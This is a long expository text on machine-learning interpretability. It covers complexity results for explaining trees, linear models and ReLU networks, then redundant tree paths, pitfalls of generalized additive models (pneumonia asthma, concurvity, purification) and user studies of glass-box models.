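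Barceló and colleagues call one class of models strictly more computationally interpretable than another, for a given query, if the query is in some complexity class for the first and is hard for a strictly higher class for the second. They compare linear models, ReLU networks and free binary decision diagrams. A decision diagram is like a decision tree, except that its branches can rejoin, and "free" means that no path tests the same feature twice. All features are yes/no, a simplification that matters little for trees and networks but does matter for GAMs, according to *Additive Models Explained* (2025).

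| Query | Decision diagrams, including trees | Linear models | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features reverse the prediction? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this set of values a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| With these features fixed, how many completions get a yes? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

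Networks are harder to explain than trees in every row, and harder than linear models in every row but the last. This agrees with the common belief about which models are interpretable. The proofs for networks rely on the fact that a ReLU network can imitate any circuit built from "and", "or" and "not", which turns hard questions about logical formulas into hard questions about a network's predictions.

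These complexity classes can't separate shallow networks from deep ones, because the queries are already hard with only a few layers. Barceló and colleagues use a finer scale, parameterized complexity, which measures how the work grows when one number in the problem stays small. Here that number is how many features to change. On this scale, finding a minimum change is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. The proof assumes that the weights have few digits and that the levels of a hierarchy of complexity classes are all different. It doesn't show whether the problem is harder for networks with 10 layers than for networks with 6.

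### Why trees and linear models change places

Sufficient reasons are easy to find in a linear model because each feature contributes separately. To find the smallest one for an approval, we sort the features by how much each supports the approval, then keep features from the top of the list until the remaining ones can't reverse it. For the applicant who scored 10 points under the loan score, the smallest sufficient reason is a clean payment record and low debts. The same list gives the minimum change, since changing the features that support the approval most reverses it with the fewest changes.

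Counting is different because it depends on how the weights combine. A loan applicant is refused if their points add up to less than the threshold, so counting refusals means counting the sets of numbers whose sum stays below a limit. This is #P-complete because it is the counting version of the knapsack problem, in which one counts the selections of items that fit within a bag's weight limit.

The difficulty comes from weights with many digits. Suppose a score has thirty features worth between 1 and 10 points each. No total can exceed 300, so a program can count how many combinations produce each total, updating the counts as it adds one feature at a time. This takes about 9,000 additions instead of checking a billion possible applicants. Barceló and colleagues prove that this approach works for linear models with small whole-number weights, but that the count is #P-complete for networks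 even with such weights. They also show that a polynomial-time method can approximate the count for any linear model to within any chosen percentage, and that under standard assumptions no such method exists for networks. Points-based credit scores are therefore much easier to explain than their entry in the table suggests.

For networks too, a program can roughly estimate what share of completions get a yes by trying random ones. With 10,000 of them, the estimate will be within one percentage point of the true share about 95% of the time. An applicant could use it to judge her chances, but it can't confirm a sufficient reason, because the sample would almost certainly miss an exception that occurs once in a billion completions.

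It is easy to count the inputs for which a decision tree predicts yes, because its leaves don't overlap. With thirty binary features, a leaf reached after testing three different features covers 2^27 inputs, and a program only has to add up these numbers for the leaves that predict yes. To find the smallest change that would flip a prediction, the program checks every leaf with the opposite prediction and picks the one that requires changing the fewest features.

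The same comparison shows why the smallest sufficient reason is hard to find. For each leaf with the opposite prediction, we list the features on which its path disagrees with the case. A sufficient reason must fix at least one feature from every list, because otherwise changing the unfixed features could send the case to that leaf. The smallest sufficient reason is therefore the smallest set that contains at least one feature from every list. Finding such a set is NP-hard in general, and Barceló and colleagues prove that it stays hard when the lists come from a decision tree.

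It is much easier to find a sufficient reason that is minimal but not necessarily the smallest. A program starts with all the features and tries to drop them one by one, keeping a feature only if dropping it would leave some list without a representative. The result depends on the order. In the loan example, dropping low debts first gives a reason with three features, although another has only two. Still, every feature in the longer reason is needed, and the method takes polynomial time. An applicant may not care that a slightly shorter reason exists, so the NP-complete entry for trees matters less in practice than it seems.

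Predictions from other models made of readable rules are harder to explain than those from trees. Rudin's lender, for example, refuses anyone who meets all the conditions of at least one rule. An applicant's known facts may guarantee refusal even if they satisfy no complete rule, because several rules may together cover all the remaining possibilities. Checking this means determining whether anyone with those facts could avoid every rule, which is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) reports a "stark contrast" between the complexity of explaining trees and that of explaining rule sets and rule lists, which seem simpler.

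### Paths with more tests than the prediction needs

People usually explain a decision tree's prediction by reciting the path to its leaf. The path is always a sufficient reason, but it can contain tests that made no difference.

An alarm that sounds if any of twenty rooms has smoke in it follows the formula x₁ or x₂ or … or x₂₀. A decision tree has to test the rooms in some order. If only the last room has smoke, the path has nineteen answers of "no smoke" followed by one of "smoke", although smoke in the last room is enough to set off the alarm. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that every tree that computes such a formula correctly has a path like this. Changing the order only changes which room comes last. With n features, the path has n tests, while the minimal sufficient reason for the prediction has one feature.

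The problem arises even though this tree has only 21 leaves and its rule fits in a sentence. The extreme case, smoke in the last room alone, is only one of the 1,048,576 possible inputs. But almost half of all inputs follow a path with at least one unnecessary test, because every path that ends in an alarm has one except the path that finds smoke in the first room.

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020), found redundancy in trees that learning programs produce. It gives an example from a well-known teaching dataset about whether to play tennis. For a humid, overcast day, the path tests both humidity and outlook, even though this tree predicts play on every overcast day, whatever the humidity.

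They then trained trees on 80 public datasets with two programs, a commercial tool called Interpretable AI and ITI. They limited Interpretable AI to a depth of six tests, while ITI often built much deeper trees. On average, 32.1% of the paths in Interpretable AI's trees were redundant, and these paths covered 20.1% of all possible inputs. In ITI's trees, an average of 46.9% were redundant, and they covered 37.7% of inputs. The share of redundant paths varied widely between datasets. With Interpretable AI, it was 86% on a dataset about cars and zero on a dataset of handwritten digits.

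The coverage figures are shares of all possible combinations of feature values, many of which never occur. A spam-detection tree whose redundant paths cover 98% of possible inputs may therefore give redundant explanations for a much smaller share of real emails. The redundancy is also often modest. In the commercial tool's trees, unnecessary features made up between 17% and 45% of the features on a redundant path, depending on the dataset, which is usually one or two conditions.

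Paths in deep trees can be much more redundant. In one of ITI's trees for diagnosing thyroid disease, a path had 40 tests, while its minimal reasons had five or six features. Some of the difference comes from the path testing the same feature more than once, so the number of irrelevant features is smaller than the difference. Even so, a doctor who reads out the path would present far more information than is needed to explain the prediction.

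Trees can have redundant paths even when they are trained to be sparse. OSDT, which Rudin helped to develop, and its successor GOSDT search for the best sparse tree, but in four published trees from these programs, between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant. One, trained on the COMPAS data, had only five leaves, and three of its paths included an unnecessary feature. Izza and colleagues also list 24 trees that textbooks and papers use as illustrations, each with at least one redundant path. They prove that a tree can have no redundant paths only if its rules have a very restricted form, which they think learning programs are unlikely to produce by chance.

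An unnecessary condition can do harm even in a true explanation. It may distract a physician from the symptoms that matter, as Izza and colleagues suggest, or persuade an applicant to change something that would make no difference, like the padded refusal notices from Faithful Defense. But a program can remove these conditions by dropping features one by one. For the commercial tool's trees, this took 0.06 seconds per tree on average, while training took 70 seconds. The experiments refute the claim that reading the path gives a minimal explanation, but they also show that a program can compute one very quickly for a tree.

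*ReasonX* (2026) defends the path as an explanation. It notes that the case for shorter reasons assumes people want brief explanations, while the path intuitively reflects how the tree reached its prediction. It also argues, fairly, that sufficient reasons are unsuited to cases with unknown values, because the tree's prediction may depend on how one fills them in. *ReasonX* further objects that sufficient reasons are generally intractable to compute, but this matters little for single trees, given how quickly the program of Izza and colleagues removed the redundancy.

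### When a question about all cases is easier than a question about one

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) extends the method from single predictions to whole models. It calls a set of features a global sufficient reason if their values determine the prediction for every applicant. Finding such a set is harder than finding a reason for one prediction when the model is linear, but easier when it is a tree or a network.

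| Query | Trees and decision diagrams | Linear models | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient reason for one case | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason for all cases | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is this feature redundant in one case? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this feature redundant in all cases? | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

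(Π₂ᵖ is to Σ₂ᵖ what coNP is to NP.)

The reversal occurs because a single prediction can have an enormous number of minimal sufficient reasons, while the model as a whole has only one. If a lender approves anyone with at least 15 of 30 good features, an applicant who has all 30 has 155,117,520 minimal sufficient reasons, one for each set of 15. These sets are all the same size, so any of them is a smallest reason, but in a complicated tree a program may have to search through a huge number of sets to find the smallest. The minimal reason for the whole model consists of exactly those features that decide the prediction in at least one possible case, and a program can find it by dropping unneeded features in any order.

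For a tree, each step only requires comparing pairs of leaves with different predictions. For a network, each step is a coNP problem, but the program needs only one such check per feature, while finding the smallest reason for a single prediction could require exponentially many. Existing verification software, which proves statements about every input in a given set, can sometimes do such checks.

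Linear models lose their advantage because the sorting method no longer works. Suppose the lender gave low debts 4 points instead of 3 and raised the threshold from 7 points to 8. A salary paid into an account with the lender would still earn 1 point, but it would never decide an application. All the other features would be worth an even number of points, so nobody could be exactly one point short without the salary point. Someone reading the formula would see a weight of 1 and naturally conclude that the salary sometimes matters.

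With five features, the mistake is easy to spot. With many features and large weights, finding it requires checking whether some combination of the other features leaves an applicant just below the threshold. This is closely related to the subset-sum problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total, and it makes the global queries hard for linear models. Small whole-number weights make the problem manageable again, for the same reason as they do for counting. In general, though, global redundancy and global sufficiency are in the same complexity class for linear models as for neural networks, even when a person has the linear model's whole formula.

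The third row of the table concerns whether a feature is redundant for a single prediction, meaning that it occurs in no minimal sufficient reason for that prediction. Home ownership was redundant in this sense for the approved applicant. Checking this is coNP-complete for a linear model too, so even for the simplest readable model, no known method is fast for every set of weights.

The global explanations that are easy to compute for trees may not be very informative. Under the original loan score, the global sufficient reason contains all five features, because each one decides the outcome for some applicant. The same will be true of many trained models. A global sufficient reason is useful for confirming that a protected feature such as gender never affects a prediction, but it gives a refused applicant no information specific to her case.

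### What the proofs leave open

The rankings compare models of the same size, not models that make the same predictions. A method that visits every leaf of a tree takes time polynomial in the tree's size, which is fast for a tree with a thousand leaves. But a tree converted from a ReLU network can have far too many leaves for any computer to visit, so replacing a network with a tree makes explanation easier only if the tree stays small.

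The hardness results also describe the worst case. If a problem is NP-hard, no method can be fast on every input unless P equals NP, but many of the inputs that occur in practice may be easy. *FAME* (2026) computes sufficient reasons for neural networks and reports that they are close to minimal. It uses abstract interpretation, which calculates limits on a program's output for a range of inputs at once. If these limits show that the prediction can't change when certain features vary, the method can discard those features without checking each combination. In the paper's experiments, this gave a better balance between running time and quality of explanation than VERIX+, the leading earlier method. However, the limits become less exact as networks get deeper, and *FAME* states that exact methods are still intractable for complex models. The proofs are therefore a poor guide to which networks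 are too hard to explain, but they make it very unlikely that anyone will find a method that is fast and exact for all networks.

Explanations that are only probably right aren't necessarily easier to compute. Such an explanation might be a set of features that preserves the prediction for 95% of completions instead of all of them. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that both the smallest and the minimal explanations of this kind can be hard to compute for trees, even though minimal reasons with a full guarantee are easy. One difficulty is that fixing another true fact can lower the probability. The approved applicant's clean payment record alone gives approval in 75% of completions, but adding that she doesn't own a home lowers this to 62.5%. So a program that drops features one by one may be wrong to stop when the next removal fails, because removing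 more features could raise the probability again.

The paper assumes that features are independent and that each is equally likely to be yes or no. It notes that real explanations may still be small enough to find. Explanations are harder to compute for classifiers written as general logical formulas. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) cites a proof that, for one common type of formula, computing probabilistic sufficient reasons is at least as hard as every problem in a class where even checking a guess requires a difficult count.

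*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) reviews the proofs about explanations that describe what would, or would not, have changed a prediction. It finds that the difficulty of computing them varies greatly with the type of model and explanation, and that for many combinations it is unknown. These gaps are also a problem for any overall ranking of models. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison depends on the choice of queries, and the table of four queries gives no reason to prefer trees to linear models in general.

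Barceló and colleagues present their work as a test of whether a formal measure, computational interpretability, agrees with common beliefs about models. They do not claim that it is the right definition of interpretability, since most definitions refer to what people understand. It measures only how much computation it takes to find an explanation. A computer can sort the contributions in a weighted sum over 5,000 features almost instantly, but the smallest sufficient reason may still contain 2,000 features, too many for any applicant to use. For a network, it might take hours of computation to find a reason with three features, which the applicant could read in a few seconds.

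## The case for large additive models and what trained ones show

Supporters of large generalized additive models base their case on what a person can see rather than on what a computer can work out. They make four claims. A person can read each term separately as a graph. The values of the terms add up exactly to the prediction, so nobody needs a second model to explain it. An expert who spots a mistake in a graph can correct it. And because the graphs can curve, the model can stay readable without distorting the data.

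Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), make this case with a model that predicts whether a pneumonia patient will die. It has one curve for each feature and a heat map for each of a few pairs of features. The probability of death is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},\qquad s=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

where β₀ is a baseline, about −2.2 for an average risk of 10%. In this model, being 86 years old adds 0.35 to s and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. If a patient's other terms are all zero, s is −0.85 and the predicted risk is 30%. Caruana and colleagues shift every graph so that its average over the training patients is zero. A positive value therefore always means more risk than average, and removing a graph doesn't push the predictions up or down overall.

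The exact sum is a matter of definition, and no later finding threatens it. The other claims depend on what happens in training.

### How an EBM is trained

An explainable boosting machine starts with a flat curve for every feature. The training program takes the first feature, say age, compares the model's current predictions with the known outcomes, and fits a small decision tree to the errors using age alone. The tree might show that the model underestimates the risk above 70 and overestimates it below. The program adds a small fraction of that correction to the age curve, then fits a tree for the next feature to the errors that remain. After the last feature it returns to age, and it may repeat the cycle hundreds or thousands of times. Because every tree for age uses only age, the program can add them into one curve made of steps. A prediction is then a sum of values from lookup tables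 (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025, *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*).

After fitting a curve for each feature, the program ranks all possible pairs of features by how well they explain the remaining errors, and adds the best few. The pneumonia model has 46 features, which make 1,035 pairs, and Caruana and colleagues kept 10 because that number worked best on held-out data. They also trained the model on 100 random samples of the patients and averaged the results, a procedure called bagging. The spread between the 100 versions gives each curve its error bars.

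Going through the features in turn affects how credit is divided when features overlap. Suppose two columns contain exactly the same information, and each step corrects a tenth of the remaining error. The first column gets 10% of the effect, the second gets a tenth of the remaining 90%, which is 9%, the first then gets another 8.1%, and so on, until the first has 53% and the second 47%. A program that always picked the most useful feature could give the whole effect to one column and still make the same predictions.

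### What a pneumonia model learned about asthma

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. The idea was to admit patients with a high risk of dying and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.)

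Another program in the project learned readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real, although the rule makes no medical sense. Patients with asthma usually went straight into intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds, in slides for a keynote talk, that people with asthma often go to a doctor sooner. A hospital that relied on the rule would have sent patients with asthma home, without the treatment that had kept their death rate low.

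The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, that asthma lowers risk. They knew several ways to fix this, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients. But they worried that the networks might have learned other such patterns, perhaps about pregnant women, without anyone knowing. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could fix that by changing one weight.

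Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and the asthma graph showed the same pattern. They also found lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and suspect that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. The 1990s project had not noticed either pattern. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk, suggests that the old neural network had also learned the chest-pain pattern, but that nobody noticed because the rule-based program had not learned it. The heart-rate graph revealed that the data had no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because values in that range had been recorded as zero.

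People found errors by reading one graph at a time, which is good evidence for the claim. Correcting the errors is harder. An expert can set the asthma graph to zero, but then the model treats asthmatic patients as if they had no asthma, when their risk without intensive care is much higher. The expert can instead redraw the graph so that asthma raises the risk, but can't estimate the size of the increase from the data, because most of the asthmatic patients got intensive care.

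The edit also leaves the other graphs unchanged. Wheezing and chronic lung disease are separate features that overlap with asthma, so their graphs may still reflect part of the benefit of early treatment. Deleting the asthma column and retraining could make this worse. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a feature and retraining changes the graphs of correlated features, and in this case those graphs could take on the effect that the expert wanted to remove.

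Experts can correct only what looks wrong to them. The asthma graph stood out because it sloped the wrong way. If aggressive treatment had only halved the apparent danger of some other disease, its graph would still slope the right way, and a doctor would probably see nothing wrong.

A test score can't show whether the repair worked either, because the test patients received the same kind of care as the training patients, and a model gains accuracy by predicting lower risk for those with asthma. Caruana (2022) notes on a slide that the unedited model is a good one for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. Presumably an insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care, while a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know what would happen without it.

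### A model too simple for its data

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, used a simulation to test the claim that a model flexible enough to follow the data closely is also easier to explain truthfully. They took real data on 14,407 people, with 79 features, and replaced the outcomes with invented ones that depended only on age and body mass index. The effect of body mass index started as a straight line, which they bent step by step into a quadratic curve. For each version they trained an ensemble of boosted trees and a linear logistic regression with a penalty that pushes unnecessary weights towards zero.

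While the effect was close to a straight line, the linear model was more accurate. As the effect became more curved, the linear model lost accuracy and gave more and more weight to features that had no effect on the outcomes. A single weight can't make the risk high for both very thin and very heavy people, but if another measurement happens to be unusual in both groups, the linear model can use it as a substitute. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that the boosted trees are preferable even where the two models are equally accurate.

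How much this result matters depends on what one wants to explain. The linear model used the irrelevant features, so its weights described the model accurately but gave a false account of where the outcomes came from. A doctor who used such weights to learn what makes people ill would be misled, but an applicant who wanted to know how a lender's linear model had treated her would not.

The simulation also doesn't include a GAM, which would probably have done well because it can represent a bent curve for a single feature. Caruana and colleagues report some direct evidence from the pneumonia data. When they replaced the continuous measurements with ranges chosen by medical experts, such as ages 40 to 54, their model's AUC fell by about 0.01. When they used splines, which are smooth curves, the graphs for age and temperature lost details that the tree-based version had picked up.

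### Equally accurate models with different graphs

Some of those details may not be real. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020), Chang, Tan and colleagues trained GAMs on ten datasets with several algorithms. The best four were the EBM, a GAM built from XGBoost (a popular program for boosted trees), splines, and FLAM, which penalises every jump in a curve and so tends to produce flat curves. On average, their AUCs differed by less than 0.2 percentage points. It is normal for many models of one class to predict almost equally well, and researchers call the set of all such models the class's Rashomon set. But the graphs of these GAMs were often quite different.

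On the Florida defendant data from the debate about the COMPAS risk score, race strongly affected the spline model's predictions of new offences. It had almost no effect in a variant of the EBM that always picks the most useful feature instead of going through the features in turn. A defendant's length of stay had no effect in the FLAM model, but the predicted risk rose steeply with it in the spline model. An auditor looking for racial bias in these data could therefore reach opposite conclusions with different software, and comparing the models' accuracy wouldn't help much in deciding which conclusion to accept.

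Chang and colleagues think sparse models, which rely on few features, are more dangerous than models that use many. A sparse model can show no effect of race because a correlated feature, such as postcode, has absorbed it. It can also predict poorly for small groups. On the Florida data, the sparse EBM's prediction error was 0.5% higher than the ordinary EBM's overall and 6% higher for Asian defendants, but there were only 31 Asian defendants, and the sparse model's error was 2% lower for the 11 Native American defendants. Census income data give somewhat firmer support, with the sparse model's error 5% higher overall and 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other".

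The choice of algorithm also affects the shape of individual curves. In data on intensive-care patients, one feature measures how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Doctors often didn't measure it in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data filled the gaps with the average, 332. The EBM and FLAM correctly showed a sharp drop in risk at 332. The spline couldn't bend that sharply, so its curve was distorted from 300 to 600.

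The EBM and the XGBoost model also showed dips in risk near systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues interpret these as treatment thresholds, above which doctors intervene more aggressively and patients do better. This is plausible, and people value these models for such discoveries. But in another experiment, the researchers kept the real patients' features and generated new outcomes from a smooth spline model, so the true curve had no jumps. The tree-based models still produced a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. A jump at a round number may therefore reflect what doctors do or how trees fit this sample, and the graph looks much the same in both cases.

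When outcomes are simulated, researchers can measure how far each learned curve is from the true one. Chang and colleagues generated outcomes from five kinds of model and scored each algorithm on all five, from 0 for the least faithful algorithm to 100 for the most faithful. They then kept each algorithm's worst score. Averaged over six datasets, these worst scores were 54 for FLAM, 52 for the XGBoost model, 38 for the EBM, 35 for splines and 23 for the sparse EBM. All were far from perfect, and the EBM scored zero on a breast cancer dataset.

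They nonetheless recommend tree-based GAMs, and the EBM comes first in their overall ranking, just ahead of the XGBoost model. (Caruana, a co-author, helped to develop EBMs.) The ranking adds up each algorithm's places on six criteria, one of which favors the use of many features. Without that criterion, the XGBoost model would lead the EBM, with 9 points to 11.5 (lower is better). Spreading the credit over many features helps reveal a hidden bias, but it can also give credit to a feature that had no effect of its own, as with the two identical columns.

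### Curves that cancel each other out

If features overlap, the curves in a GAM may even work against each other. Statisticians speak of concurvity when some combination of curves adds up to zero, or to a constant, for every case in the data:

$$c_0+\sum_i g_i(x_i)=0\quad\text{for every case, with not all terms zero}$$

One can then add any multiple of the curves gᵢ to the model without changing a single prediction on those data.

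*Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which x₁ is a random number, x₂ is its absolute value, and the outcome equals x₂. The two features are uncorrelated, so a check for ordinary correlation would miss that x₁ determines x₂. A model can predict the outcome using x₂ alone, |x₁| alone, or 5|x₁| − 4x₂. When x₁ = −2 and x₂ = 2, all three versions predict 2. But in the last version the first feature contributes +10 and the second −8, so anyone who read either term alone would think that feature was very important.

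Siems and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by training neural additive models, which are GAMs whose curves come from small neural networks, on California house price data. They trained the same model 60 times, changing only the random starting weights. The curves for the number of households and for population largely cancelled each other out. The importance of some features also depended on the starting weights. For pairs such as longitude and latitude, it tended to fall into two clusters, one high and one low. Median income, which overlaps little with the other features, had nearly the same curve every time.

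Siems and colleagues add a penalty for the average correlation between the curves' outputs. This reduced the correlation from about 0.2 to 0.05 and made the feature importances more consistent. The contributions of households and population were small. The model's typical error rose by about 10%, which they describe as maintaining high accuracy, though some users would consider that a large increase. The penalty also doesn't establish which feature really matters. The model relied on one or the other when two features were identical, and on the right one more often than not when their correlation was 0.9.

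Curves that cancel each other are probably less of a problem in EBMs. Training starts with flat curves and changes them in small steps, so two overlapping features tend to share an effect rather than develop large opposite ones. In the example with x₁ and x₂, however, x₁ would then get about half of the credit, although x₂ defined the outcome.

### Effects that can move between terms

Pair terms cause a further ambiguity that doesn't depend on the data at all. Suppose a lender gives 4 points to applicants who have both a clean payment record (a) and low debts (b), and no points to anyone else. Three models that implement this policy look completely different:

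| Model | Baseline | Curve for a | Curve for b | Pair term | Applicant with both | Applicant with a only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair term only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 if both, otherwise 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 4 | 0 |
| Large curves | 0 | 4 if yes, 0 if no | 4 if yes, 0 if no | −4 if at least one, otherwise 0 | 0 + 4 + 4 − 4 = 4 | 0 + 4 + 0 − 4 = 0 |
| Purified | 1 | 1 if yes, −1 if no | 1 if yes, −1 if no | 1 if a and b are the same, otherwise −1 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0 |

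In the first model, a clean record adds no points by itself. In the second it adds 4 points, and low debts appear to reduce its effect. An applicant gets the same score from all three models.

Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, propose choosing the purified form, in which a pair term contains only what the single curves can't express. Their algorithm moves averages out of the pair term. In the first model, the pair term is a table with 4 in one cell and 0 in the other three. The two cells for applicants with a clean record average 2, so the algorithm subtracts 2 from each and adds 2 to the curve for a. Those cells now hold 2 and −2. The column average is then 1 for low debts and −1 for high debts, so the algorithm moves these amounts to the curve for b. The pair term is now 1 where a and b are the same and −1 where they differ.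 Finally, the algorithm shifts the curve for a so that its average is zero and adds the difference to the baseline. None of these steps changes the predictions.

The calculation assumed that the four kinds of applicant are equally common. If nine applicants in ten have a clean record, and debts are independent of it, the purified baseline is 1.8 and the applicant with both features gets 0.2 for her record, 1.8 for her low debts and 0.2 for the pair. The credit for her record has fallen by four fifths, although neither the policy nor the applicant has changed. Lengerich and colleagues think the true distribution of the data is the right choice, but admit that it is seldom known. Purification is only a convention, though a good one that makes models comparable, and its results depend on the population much as Shapley values do.

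The ambiguity affects real models. In one trained on the California housing data, the unpurified pair term for latitude and longitude gave the highest prices to locations in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this oddity. Before purification, several single-feature effects in a boosted-tree model with pairs, trained on the COMPAS data, had the opposite sign from the same effects in other models. EBM-style training, which fits the single curves first, leaves less to correct. In such a model of intensive-care deaths, purification hardly changed the curve for age but considerably changed the one for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that took part in many pairs.

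Purification can't resolve the disagreements Chang and colleagues found, because their GAMs were different functions, not different ways of writing the same function.

### Reading a model with 4,456 terms

The pneumonia model has 56 terms, and a doctor could look through them all in about an hour. Caruana and colleagues trained a second model, on 195,901 hospital patients, to predict who would be readmitted within 30 days. This model has 3,956 features and 4,456 terms, so reading its graphs at one minute each would take 74 hours.

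They suggest reading such a model one patient at a time, sorting the terms by how much each adds to that patient's risk. In their experience, fewer than 100 terms usually matter for any one patient. They show the six largest terms for each of three patients. The first had a predicted risk of 93%. Her largest terms were the total number of hospital stays she had ever had and the numbers in the last 12, 6 and 3 months, followed by the doses of an antibiotic and a heart drug. This is informative, and a doctor would recognise the kind of patient.

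But the six terms account for only 1.5 of the nearly 5 points that separate her from an average patient. If all six were zero, her predicted risk would still be about 76%. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that six terms don't fully explain the prediction. The short list summarizes the sum but leaves out most of what produced the prediction.

Her four largest terms also show how hard it can be to interpret a term alone. Their features count stays over overlapping periods, so a stay last month appears in all of them. The graph for the last three months doesn't show how one fewer stay would have changed her prediction, because her values on the other three graphs would change too. A program can easily add up the four changes, but a careful reader could do so only if they knew that the features belonged together.

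### How far to trust a curve

One reply to these findings is that black-box models have the same problems, only hidden. The pneumonia model's age curve has small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues wonder whether the first has to do with retirement and whether the second is real. They assume that boosted trees and other accurate models contain similar jumps, which nobody questions because nobody sees them. That seems right, and it is a strong argument for using a GAM to look for problems in data, but a weaker one for relying on a particular curve as the reason for a decision.

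Training choices made to improve fairness can also change a model's curves. Liyanage and Thayasivam tuned an EBM that predicts incomes to approve men and women at more similar rates, changing only the training program's settings. The importance of sex fell from 0.44 to 0.14 while the AUC stayed at about 0.93, which they consider a success. But Chang and colleagues' warning about sparse models also applies here, because occupation or some other feature may now carry part of the effect that the term for sex has lost. Checking this would require comparing the predictions for men and women.

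Better error bars would help with jumps like the one at 86. Bagging gives some idea of how much a curve varies, but it has little theory behind it. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, ask how different a curve would be if one collected new data and trained again. To answer this they change the boosting procedure. The usual method adds each new tree to the previous ones, while theirs takes a running average. If f is the current curve after b − 1 rounds, t is the new tree and λ is the size of the step, the next curve is

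$$f_b=\frac{b-1}{b}\,f_{b-1}+\frac{\lambda}{b}\,t_b$$

With enough rounds, the result converges to a weighted sum of the training outcomes. Such sums are well understood, so Fang and colleagues can prove that the errors follow a normal distribution in large samples and calculate a confidence interval for every point on every curve. The calculation uses the bins into which the program sorts each feature, so the computation required doesn't grow with the number of cases.

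They compared their intervals with those of an ordinary EBM retrained on 250 random resamples, using synthetic data with 5 to 20 features. The new method's 95% intervals were right about 95% of the time, but the EBM's were right only 29% to 51% of the time. These figures are for the model's whole output, not single curves. The new intervals were five to seven times as wide as the EBM's, and the new model's predictions were less accurate.

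The comparison may be unfair to the EBM. Its error rose only from 0.51 to 0.58 as the number of features quadrupled, which suggests that most of the error was random noise in the individual outcomes. Intervals from retraining on resamples show how much the model varies and aren't meant to contain individual outcomes. Even so, the usual error bars on an EBM curve don't come with a guarantee.

The fastest version of the new intervals assumes that the features hardly overlap. A slower one assumes only that they aren't too similar, but this still excludes the strong concurvity that makes curves hardest to read. The intervals also describe what would happen if the same algorithm were run on new data, so an auditor can't use them to decide whether to believe the spline or the sparse EBM about race. And the theory doesn't yet cover yes/no outcomes or pair terms that share a feature with another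 term, both of which the pneumonia model has.

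## Experiments on which models people can predict and explain

Experts who read the pneumonia model's graphs found mistakes in it, but nobody compared them with experts who had a different kind of model. To test whether readable models help people in general, researchers show different people different models, or the same model in different forms, and count how many of the same questions they answer correctly. In some experiments, people have to work out a model's output. In others, they have to notice when the model is wrong or use it to make a decision. A model that makes one of these tasks easier may not help with the others.

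### Guessing what a system will do

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It’s Just Not That Simple*, ran two online surveys with 168 participants each. In one, people who worked in American schools answered questions about systems that predict which students will fail. In the other, people who worked in property rental and leasing answered questions about systems that predict which houses will sell for at least $645,000.

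Each participant saw one glass-box system and one black-box system. The glass-box system was either a linear regression, shown with its formula, or a decision tree, shown with its diagram. The black-box system was a random forest, and some participants also saw a SHAP chart of how much each feature contributed to the prediction.

Participants answered two questions about each system. For the first, they saw the profile of a student or a house and had to say how the system would classify it. For the second, they saw a profile and the system's output and had to name the feature most important to the system overall. They also rated how well they understood the system and how confusing they found it.

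Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between glass-box and black-box systems on either question, in either survey. This makes a large advantage for glass-box systems unlikely under these conditions. But with only 160 answers for each kind of system, the comparison could have missed a real difference of several percentage points, so it doesn't establish that the two kinds are equally easy to predict.

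The individual systems differed in ways that the averages don't show. In the housing survey, people who saw the regression or the plain random forest predicted outputs significantly less well than people who saw the tree. A black box came first in both surveys, as Bell and colleagues emphasise, but it was the plain forest in one and the forest with SHAP charts in the other, and neither did significantly better than the tree.

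The tree did worst on the second question in both surveys. In the housing survey, 71 of the 84 people who saw the regression named the official grade of the house. Of the 76 people who saw the tree, 30 named the size of the living area, 24 the size of the house above ground and 20 the grade. Bell and colleagues think many of them picked whichever feature was at the root of the tree or at the end of a branch.

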